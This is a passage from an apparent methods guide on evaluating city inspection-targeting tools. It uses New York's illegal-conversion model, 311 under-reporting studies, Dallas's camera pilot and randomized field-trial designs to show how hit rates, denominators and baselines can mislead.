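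The tool only ranked existing complaints. Every building in the 40% had both a complaint and a high score, so the comparison is between high-ranked complaints and ordinary ones. It does not show how well the model would work in buildings that nobody had reported. It may do worse there, as Washington's rat model predicted well where people had called 311 and poorly elsewhere.

The city also counted a different outcome from the one the model predicted. In *Beyond Open Data*, published in *Beyond Transparency*, Flowers explains that fatal fires and collapses are too rare to measure improvement, so the team used vacate orders as an early indicator. That is reasonable, but a building with bad wiring and no illegal rooms could be a fire risk, as predicted, and still count as a miss because it received no vacate order. A high rate of vacate orders also does not prove that the model predicts fires.

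New York had mostly handled complaints in the order they arrived, so its existing way of ordering them matters less here than it might elsewhere. But Copeland (2016) notes in *Big Data in the Big Apple* that staff gave priority to complaints containing phrases such as "no exit" or "exposed boiler". The fairest comparison would be with the complaints that this simple rule put first.

### Is the usual rate 3%, 8% or 13%?

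City officials gave several figures for the rate before the model. The 2011 announcement put it at 3%. About a year later, Flowers told the technology publisher O'Reilly that inspectors used to find conditions bad enough for a vacate order 13% of the time, and now found them in 70% to 80% of the complaints his team sent them. His office's 2013 report put the earlier rate at just under 8% of complaints.

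These figures could all describe much the same performance with different denominators. *Number of Illegally Converted Apartments Busted by City Plummets Since 2012* (Honan, 2016) reports 1,032 vacate orders for illegal conversions in 2012, and its complaint counts for each borough add up to about 18,100. Inspectors often visit more than once. In Queens, they made 17,746 visits for 9,561 complaints in fiscal year 2011, or 1.86 visits per complaint. Applying that ratio to the whole city, along with the official access rate of 46.4%, gives three different rates.

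| 1,032 vacate orders in 2012, as a share of | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | about 33,600 | 3.1% |
| Complaints | about 18,100 | 5.7% |
| Complaints where inspectors got in | about 8,400 | 12.3% |

The match with 3% and 13% may be a coincidence. The 2012 orders probably include those from the task force's own visits, and other boroughs may have needed fewer visits per complaint than Queens. But the table shows how mixing units could distort the comparison. If the 3% was a share of visits and the 40% a share of buildings, measuring both per complaint would shrink the tool's advantage from 13-fold to about 7-fold.

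The denominator of the 40% is also uncertain. The city's press release, whose title appears in the blog post *Tragedy Involving Deadly Bronx Firetrap That Lingered For Years In Foreclosure* (2011), refers to 40% of "targeted properties", which literally includes buildings the joint teams could not enter. If the 40% covers only the buildings they entered, it should be compared with a figure near 12%, and the advantage falls to about threefold.

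Chance is a smaller worry, because even if the pilot had covered only 30 buildings and produced 12 vacate orders, the 95% confidence interval for the vacate rate would run from about 22% to 58%, well above any of the usual rates.

The citywide average also combines boroughs with very different rates. Queens accounted for 71% of the 2012 vacate orders and had about 8.2 orders per 100 complaints, compared with 3.2 in the rest of the city. An inspector told DNAinfo in 2014 that the department took a more "aggressive" approach there. A random selection of Queens complaints would therefore have had a vacate rate more than 40% above the citywide rate, without using any information about individual buildings. An evaluator should compare a tool's picks with other complaints from the same borough.

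### Access, condition and decision

Three things have to happen before a vacate order. An inspector gets in, finds an illegal or dangerous condition, and decides that people must leave. The rate of vacate orders is therefore a product:

- vacate orders per complaint = access × condition × decision

Here "access" is the share of complaints where inspectors get in, "condition" is the share of those homes with a violation, and "decision" is the share of those violations that lead to a vacate order. The city publishes the first two rates. In fiscal year 2011, inspectors got in for 46.9% of illegal-conversion complaints and wrote violations at 54.7% of the homes they entered. If the usual 3% vacate rate is a share of all complaints, then about 11.7% of the homes with violations received a vacate order.

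| | Access | Condition | Decision | Vacate orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary complaints | 46.9% | 54.7% | 11.7% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary complaints, full access | 100% | 54.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Targeted complaints, if teams always got in and always found a violation | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Full access would roughly double the usual rate, from 3% to 6.4%, if the homes inspectors could not enter resemble those they did enter. Better access alone therefore cannot explain a rate of 40%, which is more than six times the estimated full-access rate.

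The last row of the table is based on the most generous possible assumptions about access and condition. Even then, 40% of the violations must have led to a vacate order, more than three times the usual share. Either the targeted homes were much more dangerous than a typical home with a violation, which would be a success for the model, or the joint teams were more willing to order people out, which would be an effect of sending firefighters and might have happened at any address.

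The two explanations are hard to separate because the decision to vacate a building depends on policy as well as danger. City Hall's plan had the joint teams ask the housing department whether a repair or a partial order would be enough before they emptied a building, which should have reduced the number of full orders. Policy later moved further in that direction. Honan reports that vacate orders fell from 1,032 in 2012 to 630 in 2015, while Queens complaints fell only from 8,889 to 8,382. The rate in Queens fell from about 8.2 to 5.0 orders per 100 complaints. The department gave reasons that don't imply homes had become safer: it said it had lost experienced inspectors, carried out fewer inspections and begun to use vacate orders only as a last resort.

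An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by recording the three steps separately for every visit. Sending some ordinary complaints to the same joint teams within the same 48 hours would help even more. If the teams emptied 15% of the homes in those complaints and 40% of the targeted ones, the 25-percentage-point difference would be the best estimate of what the model contributed.

### Homes that inspectors could not enter

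The estimate of 6.4% assumes that owners who keep inspectors out have homes like everyone else's. But department officials told the comptroller's auditors that owners of converted homes were more vigilant about barring inspectors, because they wanted to avoid fines, repair costs and lost rent.

Full access would raise the rate from 3% to 40% only if about 70% of the homes that inspectors could not enter needed a vacate order, about eleven times the 6.4% rate among the homes they did enter. That seems unlikely, since many visits must have failed simply because nobody was at home. Quinn told the council that knocking at 10 in the morning might not be enough and that inspectors might have to return at 6.

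The city had some evidence about what inspectors find when landlords let them in unknowingly. In 2010, investigators posed as tenants and answered rental advertisements on Craigslist. The Habitat Group's *Investigation* (2010) reports illegal conditions in 54 of the 62 apartments they inspected, and vacate orders for 33, or 53%. (DNAinfo (2011) counts 64 apartments, which makes it 52%.) That rate is higher than in the 2011 pilot, and the investigators used no risk model. Because the advertisements were a strong clue to illegal conditions, the result does not show what inspectors would find in the average apartment they cannot enter. It does show that a good way of getting in and a simple way of choosing apartments can together produce a vacate rate above 40%.

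Later figures are weak evidence against the idea that inspectors were failing to get into the worst homes. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2022, the access rate rose from 32.4% to 41.4%, but the share of entered homes with violations fell from 35.8% to 18.3%. If inspectors had started getting into the worst homes, that share should have risen. However, other changes after the pandemic could have caused the fall.

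The access rate is less certain than it looks. The comptroller's auditors found that inspectors in Queens failed to get into 80% of the 6,994 properties with complaints in fiscal year 2011, far worse than the citywide figure. But the same audit found that 72% of visits failed, so about 4,970 succeeded. Both figures can be right only if inspectors got into the remaining 1,400 or so properties an average of 3.6 times each. Even if inspectors got into only 20% of properties, full access would raise a usual rate of 3% to no more than 15%, under the same assumption about properties they could not enter.

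The New York model probably picked out unusually dangerous complaints, but the evidence does not support a 13-fold improvement. Part of that gap came from better access, and stricter decisions and mismatched denominators may also have contributed.

### Two different figures of 70%

Accounts of the New York model use 70% for two different measures. In the interviews with Flowers, it is the hit rate, the share of high-ranked complaints that led to a vacate order. In his office's 2013 report, it is recall, the share of dangerous homes that the buildings department would catch by flagging 30% of complaints.

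The second figure is for a filter covering all illegal-conversion complaints. The team built it from past conversion violations, and the city began using it everywhere in 2013. With about 18,000 complaints a year, 1,400 of them about dangerous homes, the filter would produce the following results.

| Complaints | Number | Dangerous homes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,400 | 980 | 18% |
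| Not flagged | 12,600 | 420 | 3% |
| All | 18,000 | 1,400 | 8% |

The filter's hit rate is therefore about 18%, well below 70%, and 2.3 times the rate for an average complaint. Copeland calls this a "233% improvement", but finding 2.33 times as many dangerous homes with the same number of visits is a 133% improvement.

Both figures of 70% could be true of a single ranking. If 70% of the top 5% of complaints led to vacate orders, those 900 complaints would contain 630 dangerous homes. The next 4,500 would then contain 350, or 8%, the same rate as for an average complaint. Nearly all of the benefit would then come from the first 900 visits, and the department would gain little by flagging more. The team seems to have used different data for the two versions, so this calculation shows only that the figures are compatible.

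### Average findings and added findings

Even a fair comparison of hit rates would not show how many findings the tool adds. In the invented city, the hit rate is 40% for the tool's top 200 buildings and 28% for complaints. Suppose the evaluator checks which of those 200 buildings already had a complaint.

| Tool's top 200 | Buildings | Serious violations | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already had a complaint | 100 | 60 | 60% |
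| No complaint | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 80 | 40% |

The city visits every building with a complaint, so it would have found 60 of the 80 violations without the tool. Those buildings are the main reason the average hit rate is high. For the buildings that only the tool would select, the hit rate is 20%, which is lower than for complaint-based inspections.

The tool can still help the city choose where to make its 200 routine visits, which now find 16 violations. The city could use them to inspect the tool's 200 highest-ranked buildings without complaints. The first 100 of these contain 20 violations. If the next 100 contain 16, the visits would find 36 violations instead of 16, and the city's total would rise from 296 to 316.

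| Invented city, 1,200 inspections | Complaint visits | Other visits | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 280 | 16 | 296 |
| Tool chooses the 200 routine visits | 280 | 36 | 316 |

That is a gain of about 7%. Someone who saw only the headline figures of 40% and 28% might expect a gain of more than 40%. For the visits that changed, the tool more than doubled the hit rate, from 8% to 18%. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these percentages, so the evaluator should always report the change in total findings for the same number of inspections.

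The gain also depends on which visits the city gives up. Suppose it kept its routine visits but skipped 100 randomly chosen complaints to inspect the 100 buildings the tool ranked highest among those without complaints. It would miss 28 violations and find 20, a net loss of 8. If it could identify 100 weak complaints that contained only 8 violations and skip those instead, it would gain 12. A swap helps only if the next building on the list is more likely to have a violation than the least promising complaint in the queue, and averages for the list and the queue do not show whether it is. The city would also need legal permission to leave the weak complaints unanswered.

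### When complaints find less than they used to

A tool can appear to improve because the complaint hit rate has fallen. New York's published figures can be used to track that rate for illegal conversions over 15 years. Multiplying the access rate by the share of entered homes with violations gives the percentage of complaints that end in a violation.

| Fiscal year | Access | Violation once inside | Violations per 100 complaints |
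|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 49.4% | 49.6% | 24.5 |
| 2011 | 46.9% | 54.7% | 25.7 |
| 2012 | 46.4% | 53.5% | 24.8 |
| 2021 | 32.4% | 35.8% | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 30.9% | 21.4% | 6.6 |
| 2025 | 26.9% | 25.3% | 6.8 |

*Department of Buildings*, a chapter of the City of New York's annual management report, shows that in the first four months of fiscal year 2026 inspectors gained access 30.9% of the time and wrote violations at 23.0% of the homes they entered, or about 7 per 100 complaints. A tool that produced violations at 25% of its addresses would have matched complaints in 2011. The same tool would now look about 3.5 times as good as complaints, even though its own performance had not changed.

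Part of the fall comes from inspectors being unable to enter homes. CBS News' *Data reveals Department of Buildings' struggle to inspect illegally converted homes* reports that the department closes a complaint if inspectors cannot get in on their third try. The complaint then counts as one that produced no finding, even though nobody learned whether it was true. If inspectors had entered every home in fiscal year 2025 and found violations at the same rate as in the homes they did enter, complaints would have had a hit rate of 25%.

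The New York City Comptroller's *Audit of the New York City Department of Buildings' Enforcement* found that the department still relies almost exclusively on 311 complaints for enforcement, which therefore depends on who chooses to call. In 2025 the department was recruiting a proactive team that would use predictive analytics to find neglected buildings. If that team inspects from the street or visits places open to the public, access will seldom be a problem, so its hit rate could exceed 7% for reasons unrelated to its predictions.

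A similar caution applies to other results from Flowers's team. Flowers told O'Reilly that the sheriff's inspections for untaxed cigarettes had a hit rate of just under 30% before his team began choosing the shops, and about 82% afterwards. Inspectors can walk into a shop during opening hours, so access is unlikely to explain much of the rise. But the sheriff may have made fewer visits after the change, which could itself raise the hit rate.

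### The comparison for each job

To test a tool that ranks complaints, the evaluator should compare how many days complaints wait under the new order and under the one staff use now. Flowers's team described the benefit of its model as a reduction in "fire-risk days". He writes that the number of illegal conversions found stays the same because inspectors eventually visit every complaint. That is a little too confident, since inspectors were getting into fewer than half of the homes. If a ranking leads the city to send joint teams or seek warrants where it would otherwise have given up, inspectors can find more illegal conversions as well as find them sooner.

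An evaluator can use the filter's figures to calculate the time saved. Suppose inspectors clear complaints in batches, each taking 40 days, and get into every home. If they visit in random order, a dangerous home waits 20 days on average. If they visit the flagged 30% first, those homes wait an average of 6 days and the rest wait 26. Inspectors then reach the 980 dangerous homes that the filter flags 14 days sooner on average, and the 420 it misses 6 days later. In total, dangerous homes wait 11,200 fewer days, or 8 fewer days per home. An evaluator who measured only the flagged complaints would report a saving of 14 days and overlook the people who now wait longer.

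New York's team planned sensible checks of this kind. Copeland describes a 60-day pilot in Queens, in which analysts emailed a daily list of priority complaints to the borough's office. After 30 and 60 days, the team measured the time between a complaint and a vacate order. They also checked that vacate orders had not risen merely because the pilot attracted attention, or because inspectors had made more attempts to get in. Those checks would catch the most obvious errors, but only random assignment could rule out the effects of other changes during those 60 days.

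A tool that chooses among places without complaints should be compared with routine inspections. Both groups should exclude buildings that have an open complaint, and the same inspectors should visit both, using the same checklist and making the same number of attempts to get in. In the invented city, this means comparing the tool's hit rate of 18% with the 8% for routine visits. The 28% hit rate for complaint inspections isn't relevant here, because the city isn't choosing between those inspections and visits chosen by the tool.

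A tool's measured improvement depends on the method it replaces, as the example of New York's fire department shows. Before the department adopted ALARM, it ranked buildings for inspection with weights that came from discussions among firefighters. According to the analytics office's 2013 report, the first quarter of inspections in that order found 21% of the severe violations, slightly fewer than the 25% expected from a random order. A model with weights based on past fires raised the figure to 71%. That is 3.4 times the old ranking's figure but 2.8 times the figure expected from a random order, so part of the improvement came from abandoning a ranking that did not work. The 71% may also be too high if the team tested the model on the same records it had used to set the weights.

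A tool that replaces complaints has to find more than the 296 violations the invented city finds now. The 1,000 buildings it ranks highest contain 250, and if its ranking is no better than chance after that, another 200 visits would add about 17, for a total of 267. Answering complaints and using the tool to choose the remaining inspections finds 316, so the city would do best to combine the two.

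Even 267 may be optimistic if the tool uses complaints as an input. To estimate how it would perform without them, the evaluator should remove every input that comes from complaints, including violations inspectors found only because someone complained, then retrain and retest the model.

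## Estimating the problems that nobody reports

Recall, unlike precision, depends on problems outside the tool's list, including those nobody has reported. In the invented city, complaints lead inspectors to 280 of the 1,000 serious violations. The tool's top 200 buildings contain 80 violations, 60 of them at buildings with complaints. An evaluator who treated the complaint records as a full list of problems would calculate a recall of 21% (60 ÷ 280). The true recall is 8% (80 ÷ 1,000), and among violations nobody reported it is under 3% (20 ÷ 720).

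Counting complaints by area is not enough to estimate unreported problems, because an area with few complaints may have few problems or few people who report them. Suppose the invented city has two districts of 5,000 buildings each.

| District | Buildings with a complaint | Violations at those buildings | Violations elsewhere | Share of violations at buildings with a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
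| North | 500 | 140 | 180 | 44% |
| South | 500 | 140 | 540 | 21% |

The two districts have the same number of complaints and the same hit rate, but South has more than twice as many violations. A tool trained only on complaints would treat the districts alike.

### Who reports, and how quickly

People in different neighbourhoods report similar problems at different speeds. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied 223,416 requests about New York street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. They accounted for the type of problem, the tree's condition and the risk an inspector later assigned. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition went unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root, sewer or pavement damage, the delays were about 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in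 Queens. Reports came faster where more residents were white, had degrees or had high incomes, though each factor alone had a modest effect.

Studies of other problems found similar gaps. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) estimated that, after three storms in New York, the average rate of reporting street flooding was 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents, and 18% higher than for Hispanic residents. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) compared New York's 311 reports with inspectors' ratings and found that richer, denser and whiter neighbourhoods reported more when conditions were equally bad.

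The studies disagree about renters. Areas with more renters reported tree problems faster, and they reported more in the study that compared reports with inspectors' ratings, but areas with more homeowners reported more floods. This may be partly because the flood study adjusted for several characteristics at once, while these results from the other two studies considered one at a time. Reporting habits may also depend on the problem, so an evaluator should not apply a correction estimated from fallen branches to blocked fire exits.

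Slow reporting and slow city responses both delay repairs. The city typically resolved the most dangerous tree problems within 2 days of their occurrence in Manhattan and within 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported such problems quickly, but the city took a long time to fix them. Treating every complaint equally would not close the gaps caused by reporting. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which proposes a system for sorting New York's complaints, notes that its own fairness measure inherits these gaps because it divides by the number of complaints.

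### New York's 2025 audit

The New York City Comptroller's April 2025 audit found that the Department of Buildings relied almost exclusively on 311. The audit focuses on one- and two-family homes, and the department does not routinely inspect existing homes of this kind. In 2022 and 2023 it received 74,035 complaints about them and attempted 71,954 inspections. The auditors concluded that the department cannot tell whether the areas with the most recorded violations have the most actual violations or only the most complaints. The department replied that building professionals, other agencies and its own inspectors also make complaints, but gave no figures.

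The audit's main finding was that seven of the ten districts with the most homes that had accumulated penalties of $20,000 or more had household incomes below the citywide median. Black households were one of the two largest groups, also in seven of the ten. Brad Lander, then the comptroller, said in the announcement of the audit that overreliance on anonymous 311 calls had "directly contributed" to unequal fines (NYC Comptroller, 2025).

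That claim combines two effects: who attracts complaints and who then pays penalties. The audit's figures suggest that much of the inequality arises after the inspection. The districts with the most violations, where the main groups were white and Asian households, were not necessarily those with the most heavily penalised homes. Most of the penalty money came from owners who missed their hearings, on whom the court imposes the maximum penalty.

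| One- and two-family homes | Violations | Penalties | Average per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner missed the hearing | 2,875 | $24.3m | about $8,450 |
| All others | 10,591 | $14.0m | about $1,320 |
| Total | 13,466 | $38.3m | about $2,840 |

Missing a hearing explains only part of the sixfold gap in average penalties. For an illegal conversion, it raises the penalty from $15,000 to $25,000, so the two groups must also differ in their kinds of violation or in how many cases the court dismissed. Still, the 21% of violations with missed hearings produced 63% of the penalties. A ranking tool could change which homes inspectors visit but would not bring more owners to their hearings.

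The evidence on location is also weaker than it appears. If half of the city's districts were below the median income, ten districts drawn at random would include seven or more below-median districts about one time in six. The auditors also counted heavily penalised homes without dividing by the total number of homes in each district. The department pointed out that District 12 in Queens, which had the largest number of heavily penalised homes (39), is among the districts with the most small homes overall. To separate the effect of income from that of the number of homes, an evaluator could compare three rates in each district: complaints per 1,000 homes, violations per inspection and penalties per violation.

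None of those rates measures under-reporting, and a poor district could have both many unreported hazards and high penalties. Complaints can also be malicious. Housing advocates told the auditors that developers report homeowners whose property they want to buy. The auditors could not check this, because most callers are anonymous.

### Repeat reports of the same problem

Liu and colleagues estimate how quickly people report problems without knowing how many problems exist. They use cases in which several people report the same one. The first report establishes that the problem exists. The researchers then count only later reports, stopping when the city inspects or repairs the tree, or after 100 days at most:

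- reports per day = repeat reports ÷ days of observation
- average delay before the first report = 1 ÷ reports per day

Suppose a city has records of 50 fallen branches in each of two districts, and each district's branches were observed for a combined 500 days. If residents of one district made 100 repeat reports, the reporting rate is 0.2 per branch per day, and the first report of a new branch takes 5 days on average. If residents of the other district made 25, the first report takes 20 days on average. The count must exclude first reports because every branch in the records has one by definition.

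An evaluator can extend this to unreported branches by assuming how long a branch lies in the street. If reports arrive at a constant rate r, the chance of at least one report in T days is 1 − e^(−rT). If a branch lies there for 20 days, that chance is 98% in the district with faster reporting and 63% in the other. Dividing the 50 known branches in each district by these chances gives estimated totals of about 51 and 79.

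The method assumes that people report independently, and as readily after the first report as before it. This assumption fails if neighbours think someone else has already called, or if an official marks the tree as reported. Liu and colleagues allow for some incidents that could never receive a repeat report, and estimate that share at 66% in their main model. The estimated delays for those incidents therefore depend on how people reported the other third.

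The researchers could check their estimates of reporting delays using Tropical Storm Isaias, because they knew roughly when the damage occurred. The estimated and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88 when averaged within 30 groups of incidents, but only 0.20 for individual incidents. The method therefore seems better for comparing groups of incidents than for judging a single case. The storm data also include only damage that someone eventually reported, so they cannot be used to confirm an estimate of how much damage nobody reported.

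A more basic obstacle for inspection agencies is that many of the most important housing violations are private problems. Only one household may know about bed bugs in a flat, whereas a fallen tree has many independent witnesses. Liu and colleagues say their method does not easily handle such private problems.

### Reports from neighbouring areas

Agostini and colleagues use location instead of repeat reports. If residents report flooding in all the areas around a census tract (a small area with a few thousand residents) but not in the tract itself, it may have flooded without anyone reporting it. For Hurricane Ida in 2021, their model estimated that having a flooded neighbouring tract instead of a dry one multiplied a tract's odds of flooding by about 1.8.

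The model also estimates the chance that residents report a flood, using characteristics such as income and race. Let p be the chance of a flood judging by the neighbours, and q the chance of a report if there is one. Then, for a tract with no report:

- chance of a flood = p × (1 − q) ÷ [p × (1 − q) + (1 − p)]

If p is 50% and nobody reports a flood, the chance that there was one falls to 17% where residents report 80% of floods, but only to 44% where they report 20%.

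The calculation assumes that floods occur in clusters and that no reports are false. The model also uses residents' characteristics to explain reporting but not flooding, so if richer people live on lower ground, it could attribute their extra reports to a greater willingness to report rather than to more flooding. If nobody in a large district reports anything, the whole district will look dry.

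The researchers tested the model by using reports from about the first four hours after Ida to predict which tracts would report later. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.68, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 for methods that ignored under-reporting. A simpler version that assumed equal reporting everywhere also scored 0.68. The test compared predictions only with later reports, so it cannot show whether the estimated unreported floods were real. Allowing for unequal reporting directed more simulated inspections to non-white residents, in line with their share of the population, but floods need not affect every group equally.

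An agency that wanted to use this method for buildings would first have to show that violations cluster as floods do. Buildings with the same landlord might have more similar violations than buildings on the same street.

### Inspection ratings combined with complaints

If inspectors visit some places without waiting for a complaint, a city can compare what they find with what residents report. Balachandar and colleagues did this with 9.6 million reports of 139 kinds of problem and about 1 million inspection ratings for five of them: streets, parks, rats, food businesses and consumer complaints. Their model uses data from inspected places to estimate how likely residents are to report a given condition, and they use that estimate to interpret reports from places without a rating.

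The model's predictions for the following six months had a correlation of 0.53 with inspectors' ratings, compared with 0.10 for a model that used reports alone. Most of that improvement came from the ratings. When the researchers withheld some of them, reports helped predict the missing ratings for rats but added little for the other four kinds of problem, including those at food businesses. Complaints are therefore unlikely to reveal much about conditions in restaurants that a health department has not inspected.

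The method assumes that the rated places are representative of the unrated ones. The researchers removed inspections that followed a report, to avoid the bias from complaints that had undermined Washington's rat model. But New York's rat records do not give the reason for a visit, so the researchers kept only visits from weeks when inspectors had visited many buildings in the same tract. Any errors in that sorting would reintroduce the bias. Even scheduled visits can be unrepresentative if an agency schedules more of them in areas it considers bad.

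The model has ratings for only five kinds of problem, so it applies their average reporting pattern to the other 134. This worked in simulated data where people reported different problems in similar ways. The conflicting results on renters are a reason to doubt that people do so in reality. The researchers also measured accuracy by assuming that each rating stayed the same until the next inspection, which could make the model look better than it is.

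### Random visits to places without complaints

Estimating unreported violations from a random sample requires no assumption about who reports. The invented city only has to sample buildings without complaints, because it already inspects the rest. It could choose the buildings for its 200 routine visits at random, with 100 in each district. Each visit would then represent 45 of the 4,500 buildings without complaints in that district. On average, inspectors would find 4 violations in North and 12 in South, which imply 180 and 540 unreported violations in the two districts.

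The estimated total of 720 has a 95% confidence interval of about 390 to 1,050. Adding the 280 violations at buildings with complaints gives a recall of 6% to 12% for the tool's top 200. This range is wide, but it excludes the 21% estimated from complaint records. The gap between the districts is less certain, and the city would need several years of visits to measure it well.

This method depends on inspectors getting in, recognising the problem and visiting at the right time. A flat with no heating in January may seem fine in July. The sample gives an estimate of how many buildings have a violation on the day of the visit, whereas complaints accumulate over the year and include problems that lasted only a few days. Spreading the visits across the year would help with seasonal problems, but short-lived ones would still be hard to count.

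### Cameras on Dallas's refuse trucks

Cameras can find visible problems without anyone complaining. Dallas began testing them in April 2026. TechSpot reports that 50 trucks carry two cameras each, and the city expects them to scan Dallas about once every 30 days. *AI Trash Trucks Spill the Dirt on City Code Violations*, from People Newspapers, reports that the cameras detected nearly 3,000 violations in a few days during an earlier pilot.

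*Dallas AI blight score* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that by 1 September 2026 the software had flagged more than 21,000 properties and the city had sent about 1,800 notices after staff review. The other 19,200 or so properties could include false alarms, real violations too minor for a notice, and cases that staff had not yet reviewed. So if every notice was correct and went to a different property, the cameras' precision could be anywhere from 8.6% (1,800 out of 21,000) to 100%.

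The ratio also changes as staff work through the flags. Brown counted almost 4,000 notices by 18 September. If the number of flagged properties had stayed the same, the ratio would have more than doubled to 19% in 17 days, with no change in the software. The city aims to send about 5,200 notices a year, which suggests that the number of notices depends partly on how many it plans to send. To measure precision, Dallas could draw 200 flagged properties at random and send an officer to each without revealing its score. It could estimate recall by also visiting a random sample of unflagged properties.

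The cameras could also help measure under-reporting. Suppose officers confirm 400 overgrown lots that the cameras found, and residents had complained about 50 of them. That suggests residents report one overgrown lot in eight. If officers confirmed 100 overgrown lots from complaints in the same period, the estimated total would be about 800. This assumes that a lot the cameras find is no more likely than any other to attract a complaint. But the worst lots on busy streets are probably easier for both cameras and neighbours to notice, which would make the estimate too low.

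Penalties can still be unequal when a city finds violations without relying on complaints. Corning (2026) reports in *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods* that citations fall disproportionately on homeowners who may be unable to afford repairs. As in New York, an evaluator should separate detection from the penalties that follow. Owners who can pay for repairs after a notice may avoid a citation, so citations could be concentrated in poor areas even if the cameras flagged every area fairly.

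The cameras photograph only what faces the street, and problems visible from there already take up much of some inspectors' time. In Huntsville, which was considering the same company's system, about 3,600 of 8,500 citations in 2024 were for overgrown vegetation, according to Axios' *Huntsville eyes AI, truck cameras to fight blight* (2025). The city hoped the cameras would free inspectors to deal with structural problems, but the cameras may also find more overgrown vegetation. They cannot show how many homes have faulty wiring or a blocked exit inside, so estimating those hazards still requires inspectors to enter homes that nobody has complained about.

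## Running a field trial of two ways of choosing

In a field trial, inspectors spend the same period visiting places chosen by each of two methods, and the evaluator compares what they find. Unlike a back-test, a trial can show what inspectors find at places the tool selects but the agency would never have visited. It also uses inspectors' time, so a good design gets a clear answer from as few visits as possible.

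### Two lists from one population

Potash (2017), in *Randomization Bias in Field Trials to Evaluate Targeting Methods*, recommends letting each method choose from the whole population and then sampling from the two lists. With a few practical details added, the steps are:

1. Fix the capacity, k, and have each method list its k places from the whole population. Neither side sees the other's list.
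2. Set aside the places that are on both lists.
3. Draw a random sample of equal size from what remains of each list.
4. Inspect both samples in the same weeks, with the same inspectors and the same checklist.
5. Subtract one hit rate from the other, and multiply by the share of each list that does not overlap:

- difference in precision at k = (1 − overlap ÷ k) × (hit rate in the tool's sample − hit rate in the other sample)

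The multiplication in step 5 accounts for the places on both lists, which cannot make one method better than the other.

Suppose the invented city wants to know whether the tool should choose its 200 routine visits. The tool lists 200 buildings that have no complaints, and inspectors list the 200 they would otherwise have visited. Forty buildings are on both lists, which leaves 160 that are only on the tool's list and 160 that are only on the inspectors'. The city draws 80 buildings by lottery from each group of 160, inspects them, and uses its other 40 visits for the shared buildings.

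| Invented city | Buildings | Inspected | Serious violations found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's list only | 160 | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Inspectors' list only | 160 | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |
| Both lists | 40 | 40 | 4 | 10% |

The hit rates differ by 12.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 10 points, or 20 more violations in 200 visits. Skipping that multiplication would overstate the gain as 25 violations. This comparison doesn't require visits to the shared buildings, but either method would have led to them anyway, and they let the city estimate the precision of each full list (18% for the tool and 8% for the inspectors).

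Inspectors should receive all the addresses in one shuffled list, without knowing which method chose each one. Every inspector also needs the same mix of addresses from the two samples. Otherwise, a strict inspector with mostly tool-chosen buildings could produce a difference that the tool didn't cause. The visits must also be alike. They may not have been in The Lab @ DC's housing test, where inspectors checked only the outside of the model's buildings because they needed an appointment with the landlord to see the inside.

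Getting the inspectors' list may be the most awkward step. Inspectors who decide each Monday where to go that week have no list of 200 to hand over, and they may choose more carefully than usual when writing one for the trial. Working in monthly rounds keeps the lists short and closer to normal practice.

### Splitting the population in half

Potash shows that a more obvious design gives a biased answer, even though it is randomized. That design splits the city's buildings into two halves at random, lets the tool choose k/2 buildings in one half, and lets inspectors choose k/2 in the other.

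The agency wants to know how the tool would do if it chose the top k places in the whole city. The top k/2 in a random half are not a random sample of those k, because the half may by chance contain more or fewer than k/2 of them. If it contains fewer, the tool has to fill its quota with places ranked below the city's top k. If it contains more, the tool leaves some of them out.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose a large city can inspect only two buildings, and the only buildings with violations are the two the tool ranks highest. The tool's precision at 2 is then 100%. In the trial, the tool chooses one building, the highest-ranked in its half. There is a one-in-four chance that both buildings with violations are in the other half, so the tool's precision in the trial would average 75%.

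For the general formula, let M be the city-wide rank of the last place the tool selects in its half. Let μ(m) be the tool's precision among its top m places, and let y(m) be 1 if the place ranked m would produce a finding and 0 if not. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Then:

- P(M = m) = C(m − 1, k/2 − 1) × C(N − m, (N − k)/2) ÷ C(N, N/2)
- expected hit rate in the trial = the sum, over every m, of P(M = m) × [(k/2 − 1) × μ(m − 1) + y(m)] ÷ (k/2)

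If the last place selected has rank m, the other k/2 − 1 places are a random draw from the m − 1 ranked above it, so their expected hit rate is μ(m − 1). The bias is the difference between this expected hit rate and μ(k). Each method has its own bias, and the trial's estimate of the difference between them is off by one minus the other. (Potash's printed formula for that difference has an extra factor of 2/k, which an evaluator should leave out because the expression above already divides by k/2.)

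The trial in effect averages the tool's precision over a range of depths around k. With a k of 100 and a large population, the last place selected usually has a rank between about 80 and 120. If precision is the same throughout that range, as it is for random selection, there is no bias. If precision falls steadily, the errors above and below k largely cancel. The bias is greatest when k is at a peak or a trough in precision, because the errors on both sides then have the same sign.

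Potash simulated both designs for a plan to inspect Chicago homes for lead hazards. The simulation covered about 30,000 children born in 2011 who lived in homes built before 1978, the year the United States banned lead paint for homes. A model ranked the children by their risk of lead poisoning, and the simulation compared the 100 children ranked highest with 100 chosen at random. Nobody had inspected these homes proactively, so the simulation used blood lead tests in place of inspection results.

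| Simulated trial, k = 100 | Average estimate of the difference | Standard deviation | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population split in half | 0.291 | 0.064 | 0.009 |
| Samples from two lists | 0.282 | 0.063 | 0 |

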